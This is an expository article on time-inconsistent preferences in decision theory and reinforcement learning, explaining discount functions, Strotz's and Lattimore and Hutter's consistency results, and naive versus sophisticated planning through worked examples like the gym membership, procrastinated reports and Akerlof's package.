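# Naive, sophisticated and resolute policies for agents with time-inconsistent preferences, in decision theory and reinforcement learning

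## Time-inconsistent preferences and Markov decision processes

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it will later want to abandon the plan it now ranks best, even without learning anything new. An example is a smoker who resolves to quit after the weekend, then on Monday postpones quitting until after the next weekend. Decision theorists describe three ways of acting with such preferences, called naive, sophisticated and resolute, and disagree about which is rational. Computer scientists have since applied these notions to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that act to collect reward over time. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, allows exact definitions of all three and proofs about them.

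### Reversals without new information

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses a consumption plan for some future period to maximise its utility as he sees it now. He faces no uncertainty, and his later desires and means turn out as he expects. Strotz concluded that if the person is free to reconsider the plan, he will generally not keep to it.

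Strotz's problem differs from an ordinary change of mind because it stipulates that all the consumer's expectations come true. Someone who calls off a picnic because the forecast has turned is acting on new evidence, and she is still following her full plan, which was to go unless it looked like rain. Strotz's consumer does not acquire a taste that he did not foresee, either. Only the date from which he looks at the future has changed. The psychiatrist Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, includes the same condition in his definition of impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, without any new information about its value.

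Strotz saw that a person can have two quite different reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. He may care about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or he may care about it less than he otherwise would because 26 September is still months away. The birthday stays where it is as the year goes on. The delay shrinks, so a weight that depends on delay changes even when the facts do not. It is convenient to speak here of the time-t self, meaning the agent as it is at time t, with the preferences it has then. A reversal is a disagreement between two selves about the same future. (Certain attitudes to risk can also set an agent's selves against each other, but the disagreement at issue here comes from delay.)

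### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight an agent now attaches to a reward t steps in the future, with d(0) = 1. The agent values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, ... by the weighted sum d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + ... and prefers the stream with the larger sum. The discussion below uses four discount functions.

| Discounting | Weight d(t) | Ratio d(t+1)/d(t) |
|---|---|---|
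| Exponential | γ^t | γ at every delay |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt) | (1+kt)/(1+k(t+1)), which rises towards 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ... | βδ at the first step, δ at every later one |
| Fixed window | 1 if t ≤ n, otherwise 0 | 1 inside the window, 0 at its edge |

Exponential discounting is the standard model in economics. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937, weighting utility t periods away by (1/(1+ρ))^t, with a single discount rate ρ. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities weighted this way, and he disclaimed any link with welfare. The paper attributes the model's success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula, and says no research had shown that people behaved that way. Exponential discounting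 is easier to justify for an agent that faces the same chance 1−γ of dying at each step and cares about nothing after its death, because γ^t is then the probability that it will be alive to receive a reward t steps away. Frederick and colleagues would call this time discounting, their term for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty. They reserve "time preference" for preferring utility sooner simply because it is sooner.

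Hyperbolic discounting came from psychology. Ainslie derived curves of this shape from experiments on how subjects divide their choices between concurrent sources of reward, and he credits the formula with k, the degree of impatience, to James Mazur (1987). With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight in the first step of delay, but about 3% of its remaining weight between steps 30 and 31.

The quasi-hyperbolic function imitates the hyperbola's steep initial drop and is exponential after that. It multiplies the value of every future reward by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Economists call this extra discounting present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the function in 1968 for transfers between generations, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices in the 1990s. Ainslie thinks economists adopted it more for its tractability than for its fit, and he objects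 that it loses the hyperbola's long, high tail. In his example, four rewards of 10 arrive after 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, and the exponential and hyperbolic curves are set so that both value the nearest reward at 1.0. The four rewards together are then worth 1.111 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one.

Because of that tail, the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has infinite value, and so does a reward of 2. To compare plans under hyperbolic discounting, one has to restrict the environments, for instance to ones that are sure to end.

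With a fixed window, the crudest of the four, the agent gives full weight to the next n steps and ignores the rest. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead do roughly this.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a standard example of a reversal. Many people say that they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet 30 days later, offered $100 on the spot or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. With k = 0.2 per day, the $100 is worth 100/7 today, or about $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.28, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 the $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $91.67, so the agent takes the $100. The preference switches when the smaller payment is five days away and both are worth exactly $50.

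The other discount functions give different preferences over the same pair. An exponential discounter prefers the $110 if 1.1γ exceeds 1, and its preference is the same every day. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 prefers the $110 until day 30, then switches to the $100 because the $110 is worth only about $76 to it that day. With a seven-day window, the reversal runs the other way. On day 23 the agent sees only the $100 and prefers it. From day 24 it sees both and prefers the $110.

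It is less clear than the example suggests how often people's preferences reverse in this way. Suppose someone tells an experimenter that she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Her preferences have not reversed, because she gave both answers at the same time. To predict that they will, we must assume that in 30 days she will still prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. This assumption is called time invariance, and it means that her preferences depend on the delays before payment, not on the date she is asked. Schwarz points out that without it, a person can treat near and far delays differently and still agree with her future self about what is best on any given day.

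*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports experiments designed to distinguish these properties. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those gave the same answer for near and far pairs of dates. About half of the subjects who reversed their choices over time had shown no particular preference for the immediate payment when asked on a single day. So a discount curve that is steep at first and then shallow, measured in one sitting, is weak evidence that a particular person will abandon her plans, and some people without such a curve abandon theirs.

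### Which discount functions are consistent

Strotz proved that if weights depend on delay alone, only exponential discounting rules out reversals. The argument is short in discrete time. Assume that all weights are positive, and take a reward x that arrives t steps from now and a reward y that arrives one step after it, with t at least 1. Today's self prefers to wait for y when d(t+1)·y > d(t)·x, which is to say when

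x/y < d(t+1)/d(t).

One step later both rewards are a step closer, and the self of that moment prefers to wait when

x/y < d(t)/d(t−1).

If the two right-hand sides differ, there are rewards whose ratio x/y lies between them, and the two selves disagree about those rewards. The selves therefore agree on every pair of rewards only if d(t+1)/d(t) = d(t)/d(t−1) for every t. This makes the ratio a constant, γ, and since d(0) = 1, d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, under exponential discounting, every remaining weight grows by the same factor 1/γ^n after n steps, which cannot change which of two sums is larger.

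The dollar example fits this. The ratio of the payments is 100/110, or about 0.909. With k = 0.2, this falls between the ratio of weights when the payments are now and tomorrow (0.833) and the ratio when they are 30 and 31 days away (0.972).

Strotz used a continuous-time model of a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a period. The best plan equalises the discounted marginal utility of consumption across dates. When the consumer solves the problem again later with the remaining stock, his new plan matches the rest of the old one only if his discount function falls at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the harmony case. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

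The theorem implies only that there is some choice over which a non-exponential discounter would reverse its preference, not that it would do so in every situation or even in most. Consistency also does not require patience. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.1 gives very little weight to future rewards, but its preferences never reverse as time passes.

The theorem also leans on its premise that weights depend on delay alone. Children plan a few months ahead and adults plan for retirement, so one may well want weights that change with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the premise. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the time-k self gives to a reward arriving at date t. Each self now has its own list of weights, one for each date still to come, and the lists need not resemble each other. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is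 time consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k·d_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

In words, each later self's weights must be a multiple of the first self's weights over the remaining dates, so the selves may use different scales but must agree on the relative weight of any two dates. The proof again uses a choice between two rewards at two dates. For both selves to be indifferent between the same pair of rewards, their weights for those dates must have the same ratio. Strotz's result is a special case. If weights depend only on delay, then d_2(t+1) = d_1(t), because the reward is equally far off in both cases. By the theorem, d_2(t+1) = α_2·d_1(t+1). Together these give d_1(t+1) = d_1(t)/α_2, so each of the first self's weights is the previous one divided by α_2, which is exponential discounting.

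A fixed deadline now passes the test. If an agent counts every reward up to date m in full and none after it, its weights on the remaining dates are the same at every age, so every α_k is 1. A window that slides along with the present fails. With n = 1, the first self counts dates 1 and 2, while the second self counts dates 2 and 3. The second self's weight on date 3 is 1, which is not a multiple of the first self's weight of zero.

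Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a sliding window can end up with nothing. At each step the agent may cash in or carry on. Cashing in pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, always rising but staying below 1, while carrying on pays nothing. An agent with n = 1 that replans at every step first sees 1/2 now and 2/3 next, so it carries on, planning to cash in at the second step. At the second step it sees 2/3 now and 3/4 next, so it carries on again, and it never cashes in. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the same payments, as seen from the start, at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075, 0.5832 and less after that, so it plans to cash in at the third step and follows that plan.

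The theorem also allows an agent to grow more patient and remain time-consistent. Under what Lattimore and Hutter call power discounting, date t has weight t^(−β), with β > 1, whatever the agent's current age. The curve is steep early and flat late, like a hyperbola, but preferences never reverse because the weights stay fixed to calendar dates. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount exponentially at every moment, but with a factor that changes over time. These agents can reverse their preferences. Suppose an agent uses a factor of 0.95 per day today and 0.8 per day a month from now. Today it prefers the $110, because 1.1 × 0.95 is more than 1. On day 30 it takes the $100, because 1.1 × 0.8 is less than 1. Halevy's subjects who reversed without any present bias may discount in this way.

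Small departures from time consistency cause only small losses. Lattimore and Hutter compare the first self's best plan with what an agent gets by replanning at every step, valuing both by the first self's discount weights. The loss from replanning is at most a sum of the differences between the selves' weights, plus an arbitrarily small error. An agent that tries to discount exponentially but makes rounding errors will therefore not end up like the agent that never cashes in.

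### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount function. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many MDPs also have a terminal state, where the run stops. Textbook MDPs use an exponential discount rate γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) replace it with an arbitrary discount function d and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

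A history is the sequence of states and actions up to and including the present state. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, so the agent can act differently in the same state at different times or after different pasts. A stationary policy depends only on the present state. Whether a policy needs to use earlier parts of the history often depends on how the modeller defined the states. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two nights in a row. A stationary policy can alternate between the two if the state records last night's dinner, but otherwise the policy has to use the history to alternate.

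Policies can also be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic policy always specifies a single action, while a randomised policy may choose among several at random. This distinction is independent of memory, so a policy can be stationary and randomised, or deterministic and history-dependent.

The value of a policy after a given history is the expected discounted reward of following it from then on. Its Q-function gives the expected discounted reward of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Both measure delay from the present step, so the present reward has weight d(0) = 1 no matter how long the run has lasted. With exponential discounting, measuring delay from the present instead of from the start of the run multiplies all values by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. One policy can then be best from every state and at every time,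 which is what "optimal" ordinarily means for an MDP. With any other discount function, changing the point from which delay is measured can change the ranking.

### The gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a small deterministic MDP. At the start, the agent can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. Once it has the membership, it can exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home, with a reward of 0. If it exercises, it enjoys being fit at the next step, with a reward of 30. The episode ends when the agent goes home or after it enjoys being fit. The agent knows all the rewards before it begins.

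The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it weights rewards at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0. The best plan is therefore to buy the membership and use it. Once the agent has bought it, the fee is already spent, exercise is immediate, and the enjoyment is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

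| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | 1 | −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer available |

The reversal has the same cause as the one with the dollars. Exercising is worthwhile only if the enjoyment has more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight of the effort. The ratio of the two weights is 2/3 from the start, but 1/2 from inside the gym. An exponential discounter would apply the same γ at both points, so it never pays for a membership that it will not want to use. It buys the membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and never buys one if γ is lower.

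The hyperbolic agent's selves do not agree in this way. The self at the start and the self with the membership card apply the same discount function to the same facts but rank exercise and going home in opposite orders, so "do what is best by your preferences" no longer specifies one course of action. At each moment, a naive agent follows the plan that is best by its present preferences, assuming that it will carry the plan out, so it buys the membership and then goes home. At each moment, a sophisticated agent takes the action that is best given what its later selves will actually do, which here means never buying the membership. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and keeps to it when its preferences change, so it buys the membership and exercises.

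## Naive choice

At each step, a naive agent finds the plan that is best by its current preferences, takes the first action of that plan, and then plans again. Formally, let h be the history up to time t, and let π_t be a policy that maximises the time-t self's expected discounted reward from h onwards. The naive policy takes the action π_t(h). The rest of π_t does not affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent chooses its next action using π_{t+1}.

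At the gym, the hyperbolic agent therefore buys the membership and then goes home, having lost 1. This is the worst of the three possible outcomes by the first self's weights.

The definition does not always determine what a naive agent will do, because two plans can tie. Lattimore and Hutter note that the way a naive agent breaks ties can change the value it gets, whereas an exponential discounter gets the same value either way. If the membership cost 2 instead of 1, buying it and exercising would be worth −2 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 0 at the start, the same as going home. An agent that chose to go home would get 0, while one that bought the membership would go home one step later and lose 2.

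### The false belief

A naive agent has time-inconsistent preferences and a false belief about what it will do later. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, give a pair of examples that separate the two. In a version with numbers filled in, someone has to write a report, which will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. She counts effort on the present day double. On Thursday the three options look like 2, 1.5 and 2.25, so she plans to write the report on Friday. On Friday the remaining two look like 3 and 2.25, so she leaves it until Saturday. If she had known on Thursday that she would do this, she would have compared 2 with 2.25 and written the report at once. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the false belief causes the delay.

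Now suppose the report is due on Friday. She still puts it off on Thursday and loses 1.5 units of utility instead of 1. This time she correctly predicts what she will do, so the extra 0.5 is due to present bias alone.

With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an agent that expects to carry out today's plan is in effect expecting its present bias to disappear tomorrow. Today it applies the same factor β to every future reward, so it wants its later choices among those rewards to be made as if β were 1. Hyperbolic discounting has no separate present-bias factor that could disappear, so it is better to define naivety as expecting to carry out the plan.

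Naivety is also different from short-sightedness. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.1 is short-sighted but not naive. Strotz mentions in a footnote that a person who keeps revising his plans may spend more cautiously than a consistent planner who discounts the future more steeply.

*Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) defines naivety without referring to beliefs. It compares a person's ranking of menus in advance with her later choice from the menu. Suppose she would rather be committed to p than to q. If she wants p added to a menu that contains only q, she evidently expects to choose p. A naive person may want p added and then choose q, as the gym's customer does when she pays for the option to exercise and then doesn't exercise. The definition rules out the opposite mistake, in which she expects to give in to a temptation that she will resist.

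### From Strotz to Pollak

Strotz drew the naive consumer's path as a series of arcs. The consumer follows his first plan until he reconsiders, then follows the plan that is best given what he has left, and so on. In a discrete example, suppose he has 120 units to consume over three periods, has logarithmic utility, and discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so he consumes 60 and plans to consume 30 in each later period. In the second period, his weights for the remaining two periods are 1 and 1/2, so he consumes 40 instead of the planned 30 and leaves 20 for the last period.

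A naive agent who reconsiders continuously follows each plan only for an instant. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) works out the resulting path with two differential equations. The first gives the best plan from any date and capital stock, and the second makes the actual path tangent at every date to the plan that is best on that date.

Strotz called people who do not recognise their inconsistency "spendthrifts", though he also wrote of those who "naively resolve" what they will do later. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, credit the labels "naive" and "sophisticated" to Strotz and Robert Pollak, while Tyson says they apparently come from a 1968 paper by Pollak. That paper also showed that Strotz had made a mistake in analysing consumers who foresee their inconsistency. According to Tyson, efforts to correct this mistake drew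 theorists' attention to sophisticated planners, and later applied work assumed sophistication with little argument, as if it were standard practice.

Pollak also noticed that with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated consumers behave identically. In the example, suppose the first self knows that its successor will consume two-thirds of whatever is left, R, rather than half. Its value for the last two periods is then ½·log(2R/3) + ½·log(R/3), which is log R plus a constant. An equal split would also give log R plus a constant. The constant does not affect how much to leave, so the first self consumes 60 whether it predicts its successor's choice correctly or, like the naive consumer, wrongly expects an equal split.

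In general, the naive path is harder to defend. Tyson quotes a 1973 complaint by Blackorby and colleagues that, in hindsight, the naive planner's behaviour "makes no sense from any point of view". The logarithmic case is again an exception. Someone with fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three periods would also choose 60, 40 and 20, and would never revise the plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such a plan effectively consistent.

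### An endless delay

Naive choice can leave an agent with no reward at all, as Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent with a one-step window shows. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), and the agent compares that reward only with the one for stopping at the next step. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never stops.

| Step | Payment for stopping now | Payment for stopping next step | Gain from waiting |
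|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.008 |

The gain from waiting shrinks towards zero but is always positive, so the agent always waits and never earns anything, even though every self expects to collect at least 2/3.

Impatience is not the cause, since two agents that are more eager for immediate reward than the agent with the window end up with more. The exponential discounter with γ = 0.1 takes 1/2 at the first step because it values 2/3 at the next step at only 0.067. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 1/2 also stops at once, because every later reward is below 1 and so is worth less than 1/2 to it. Strotz described a similar case, in which a miser keeps postponing the expenditure he is saving for. He attributed this to a discount function that rises just after the present, so that spending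 soon looks better than spending now.

The damage also depends on the chain having no end. If it stopped at step 100, the agent would wait until then and collect 100/101. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely seem to have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

### How much replanning can cost

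Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the cost of replanning uses a distance between two selves' weights. Let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights of the time-j self and the time-k self, over all dates that still lie ahead of both (including the later self's present). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first self's loss from naive choice is at most

ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + ... + D(t−1, t).

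Here t is the first date by which the rest of the first self's best plan is worth at most ε to that self, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

If the time-2 self drops plan A for plan B, it must value B at least as highly as A. The rewards of the two plans differ by at most 1 on any date, so the time-1 self can prefer A by at most the distance D(1, 2). Later revisions add similar terms, and D(1, t) accounts for the difference between the first self's weights and the last self's.

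The bound is small for an agent that discounts exponentially but looks only a limited number of steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, each self gives date i the weight 0.9^i if the date is within its horizon and 0 otherwise. Each self's weights then differ from its successor's on only one date, and the bound is less than 0.09. By comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would be worth about 9 to the first self.

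The bound depends on the scale of the weights, so the selves should be put on a common scale before applying it. If each self gave its own present a weight of 1, even an exponential agent's successive weights would differ by 1 in total, although the agent never changes its plan. For the agent with the one-step window, whose weights are 0 and 1, the bound is 4, while the first self loses 2/3.

Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the bound is nearly tight. The agent can start collecting almost 1 per step whenever it likes, and the rate is slightly higher the later it starts. Each self gives no weight to the present step and a small weight δ to every later step before a fixed date t. By its own weights, a self loses nothing by waiting a step and gains a better rate, so every self puts off starting, and the agent collects only one reward. All the distances equal δ, so the bound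 is tδ. The actual loss is only a few multiples of δ smaller, which hardly matters when t is large. Small disagreements can therefore add up to a large loss if the agent revises its plan often enough.

### Partial naivety

Most people presumably know something about their own weaknesses. O'Donoghue and Rabin model this by giving a quasi-hyperbolic agent a belief, β̂, about the β that its later selves will apply. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β and a fully naive one has β̂ = 1. A partially naive agent has β < β̂ < 1, so it foresees its bias but underestimates it.

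A small error in β̂ can cause an endless delay, as a story of George Akerlof's helps to show. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells it: Akerlof had a package to send, and each day he resolved to send it the next day, until months later a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Suppose that sending the package takes 100 units of effort, each day of delay adds another 23 units later on, β = 0.8 and δ = 1. Sending it today takes 100 units, while sending it tomorrow appears to take 0.8 × 123 = 98.4 and sending it in two days appears to take 0.8 × 146 = 116.8. The sender will therefore accept a delay of one day but not two.

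Now suppose the sender believes that β will be 0.82 from tomorrow on. A self with that β would put the cost of another day's delay at 0.82 × 123 = 100.86, and would send the package at once. So the sender waits, expecting to send it tomorrow. The same reasoning applies every day after that. After five days the delay has cost 115, more than the effort of sending the package. With an accurate belief, the same person would have waited one day at most.

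The error of 0.02 does so much harm because it changes the prediction about tomorrow from "wait" to "send". Any β̂ above about 0.813 would do the same. But with the same β̂ of 0.82, the sender would send the package immediately if delay cost 26 a day, and would delay by no more than a day if it cost 20. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that severe procrastination requires some minimum degree of naivety in any particular environment, but that any degree of naivety, however slight, produces it in some environment.

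"Choice and Procrastination" (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2001) shows that giving a naive person more tasks to choose from can make her procrastinate. She chooses which task to do by its long-run net benefit, but decides whether to do it today by comparing the immediate effort with the loss from a short delay. Someone who would sign up at once for a pension plan with a single investment option may never sign up for one with many, because she always intends to work out the best option soon.

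These results depend on the person not learning enough from experience, an assumption that O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge is central. After a hundred days of expecting to send a package tomorrow, she might reasonably start to doubt that she will. They suggest that people may come to recognise their problem in general and still underestimate it in each new case. This is plausible for a series of different chores but less so for one package. Ahn and colleagues extend their own model to people who become less naive over time.

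### Naive planning on graphs

Kleinberg and Oren studied how much naive planning can increase an agent's total cost across all possible tasks. They represent a task as a directed graph without cycles, in which the nodes are stages of progress and each edge has a cost. The agent must get from a start node to a target. At each node it chooses the lowest-cost path to the target, counting the next edge in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It follows the first edge of that path and then recalculates.

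In the first example, β = 1/2 and there are three routes. The second and third routes share their first edge, which leads to a junction.

| Costs along the route | True total | As seen from the start | As seen from the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | no longer available |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on the second route, switches to the third at the junction and pays 26, although it could have paid 20.

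The ratio of the agent's total effort to the minimum possible effort can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. The report due on Saturday shows this growth if the effort it requires rises by half each day and the writer gives present effort double weight. The writer then always prefers to wait another day, and after 20 postponements, a report that would have taken 1 unit of effort takes about 3,325. Akerlof's package is a milder case because each day of delay adds a fixed loss.

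Kleinberg and Oren show that any graph with a sufficiently high cost ratio must contain a large version of Akerlof's example, which appears when parts of the graph are deleted and others merged. They conjectured that this structure is the worst case, and *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed it by proving a tight upper bound for graphs without the structure. Kleinberg and colleagues show that agents who are partially aware of their bias but underestimate it can also incur exponentially high costs. According to *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020), later work let the bias parameter β vary at random from step to step and found conditions on its distribution under which the worst-case ratio is constant, and others under which it is exponential.

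Naive agents do much better when they collect rewards than when they incur costs. Let b = 1/β, so that the present counts b times as much as the future. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the largest possible total. The agent chooses the step that maximises the best total still available afterwards plus b times the immediate reward. This sum is at least as large as the best total available before the step, so each step reduces what the agent could still collect by at most b times what it has just collected. There is no such guarantee with costs, because a single step with a low immediate cost can multiply the lowest remaining cost by almost b, and the next step can do so again.

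## Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated agent has the same preferences as a naive one but predicts correctly what it will do later. At each step it takes the action that is best by its present preferences, given how its later selves will act. Those selves are sophisticated too, so the agent must also take into account what they will predict about the selves after them. Decision theorists therefore treat the problem as a game between the agent's successive selves.

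### A game among the selves

The game has one player for each time step. The time-t self chooses only the action for step t, and it values the remaining rewards by its own discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where no self can gain, after any history, by changing its own action while the other selves follow the policy. This condition applies even to histories that never occur, such as the one where a sophisticated agent buys a gym membership. The agent declines to buy one because of what it would do if it had one.

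When a run is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, backward induction finds the sophisticated policy. It starts with what the last self would do in each situation it could face, then finds what the self before it would do given that, and so on back to the start. In the gym example, the last decision comes after the agent has bought the membership, and the last self would go home. The first self would like to buy the membership and exercise, but buying would lead to going home with a loss of 1. Going home at once is worth 0, so the agent doesn't buy. It avoids the naive agent's loss but doesn't carry out the plan its first self ranks highest.

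An exponential discounter can sum up the future in one number, the value its next self will give to the best plan from there, and multiply that number by γ. A sophisticated agent can't do this, because its next self weighs the same rewards differently. It has to use the next self's weights to predict what that self will do, and then apply its own weights to the rewards that follow. Marín-Solano and Navas (2007), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, derive a recursion of this kind for investors choosing how much to consume and how to invest the rest. They remark that optimality has no role in the recursion, because what is optimal for one self is generally not optimal for the next.

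### Consistent planning

The idea goes back to Strotz, who described two options for a person who distrusts his future behaviour. He can precommit, or he can follow what Strotz called the strategy of consistent planning, rejecting every plan that he would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. In the gym example, this rules out the plan to buy and exercise.

Strotz's own solution for the consumer with a fixed stock was wrong. He concluded that a consistent planner replaces his true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment, so only the slope of the true function at zero delay would matter. In his derivation, each self can rearrange consumption within a short interval but cannot change the interval's total, so no self decides how much to leave to its successors. In Pollak's correct solution for logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated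 consumers both consume a share of the stock equal to 1 divided by the sum of all the weights, which was 1/(1 + ½ + ½) in the earlier example with 120 units. Changing the weight of the distant future therefore changes consumption today, even if the slope at zero delay stays the same. In a footnote, Strotz mentioned the version that later theorists used, in which each self chooses only its own period's consumption, and said that his work on it was incomplete.

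In general, no fixed set of weights, exponential or otherwise, reproduces sophisticated choice. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an agent whose first self gives three dates the weights 2, 1 and 2, while its second self gives the last two dates the weights 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 on the first date and nothing afterwards. Otherwise it gets 1 on the first date, and its second self chooses between rewards of 3 and 0 or 1 and 3 on the last two dates. The second self values these options at 9 and 6, so it would choose 3 and 0. Declining the 4 is therefore worth 2 + 3 = 5 to the first self, while taking it is worth 8, so the first self takes the 4.

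If that 3 is reduced to 1, the second self would choose 1 followed by 3. Going on is then worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 to the first self, so the agent goes on. It took the rewards 4, 0, 0 before the change and 1, 1, 3 after it, although both sequences were available each time. The only reward that changed belonged to an option that the agent took in neither case. An agent maximising a sum of rewards with fixed weights would rank the two sequences the same way in both cases.

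### A task to be done once

Foresight helps in some problems and hurts in others. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a task that an agent must do once within four periods. In each of the first three periods the agent can act or wait, but it cannot commit to acting later. If it has not acted by the fourth period, it must act then. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so it gives payoffs in every later period half the weight of present ones.

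In the first version, a person has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect which Saturday she chooses. Someone with time-consistent preferences (β = 1) writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3. The naive and sophisticated writers compare the value of the film they would miss now with half the value of the film they expect to miss if they wait.

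| Saturday | Cost now | Naive: half the lowest later cost | Sophisticated: half the cost that waiting will lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, waits | 2.5, waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4, waits | 6.5, acts |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, waits | 6.5, would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to act | would have to act |

The naive writer waits until the fourth Saturday to write the report and misses the best film. The sophisticated writer can safely put it off on the first Saturday because she knows she will write it a week later. On the second Saturday, she sees that she would not write it on the third, so waiting would mean missing the film worth 13 to her, not the one worth 8. She therefore writes the report on the second Saturday and misses a film worth 5.

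In the second version, the person has a coupon for one film, so using it brings an immediate reward of 3, 5, 8 or 13. A time-consistent person waits for the 13.

| Saturday | Reward now | Naive: half the highest later reward | Sophisticated: half the reward that waiting will lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5, waits | 2.5, acts |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5, waits | 4, would act |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, acts | 6.5, would act |
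| 4 | 13 | would have to act | would have to act |

The naive person gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8, while the sophisticated person goes on the first and gets 3. She knows that she would give in on the third Saturday, so she sees no point in waiting on the second, and therefore none in waiting on the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players who expect betrayal in the last round betray each other from the start.

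O'Donoghue and Rabin's "Doing It Now or Later" proves that when a task must be done exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive one with the same preferences. The naive person overrates waiting because she expects to behave well afterwards. Acting sooner helps someone who would otherwise procrastinate, but it hurts someone who already tends to act too early. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person may even act sooner than a time-consistent one. Suppose a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, at an immediate cost of 3, 8 or 13, for a later benefit of 12, 18 or 18, and that she gives all future costs and benefits half weight. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net benefit of 10. On Saturday, however, she would compare 18/2 − 8 = 1 with (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 and put the paper off. A sophisticated student foresees this on Friday, so she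 compares writing at once, worth 12/2 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, worth 2.5. She writes on Friday, while a naive student plans to write on Saturday and ends up writing on Sunday.

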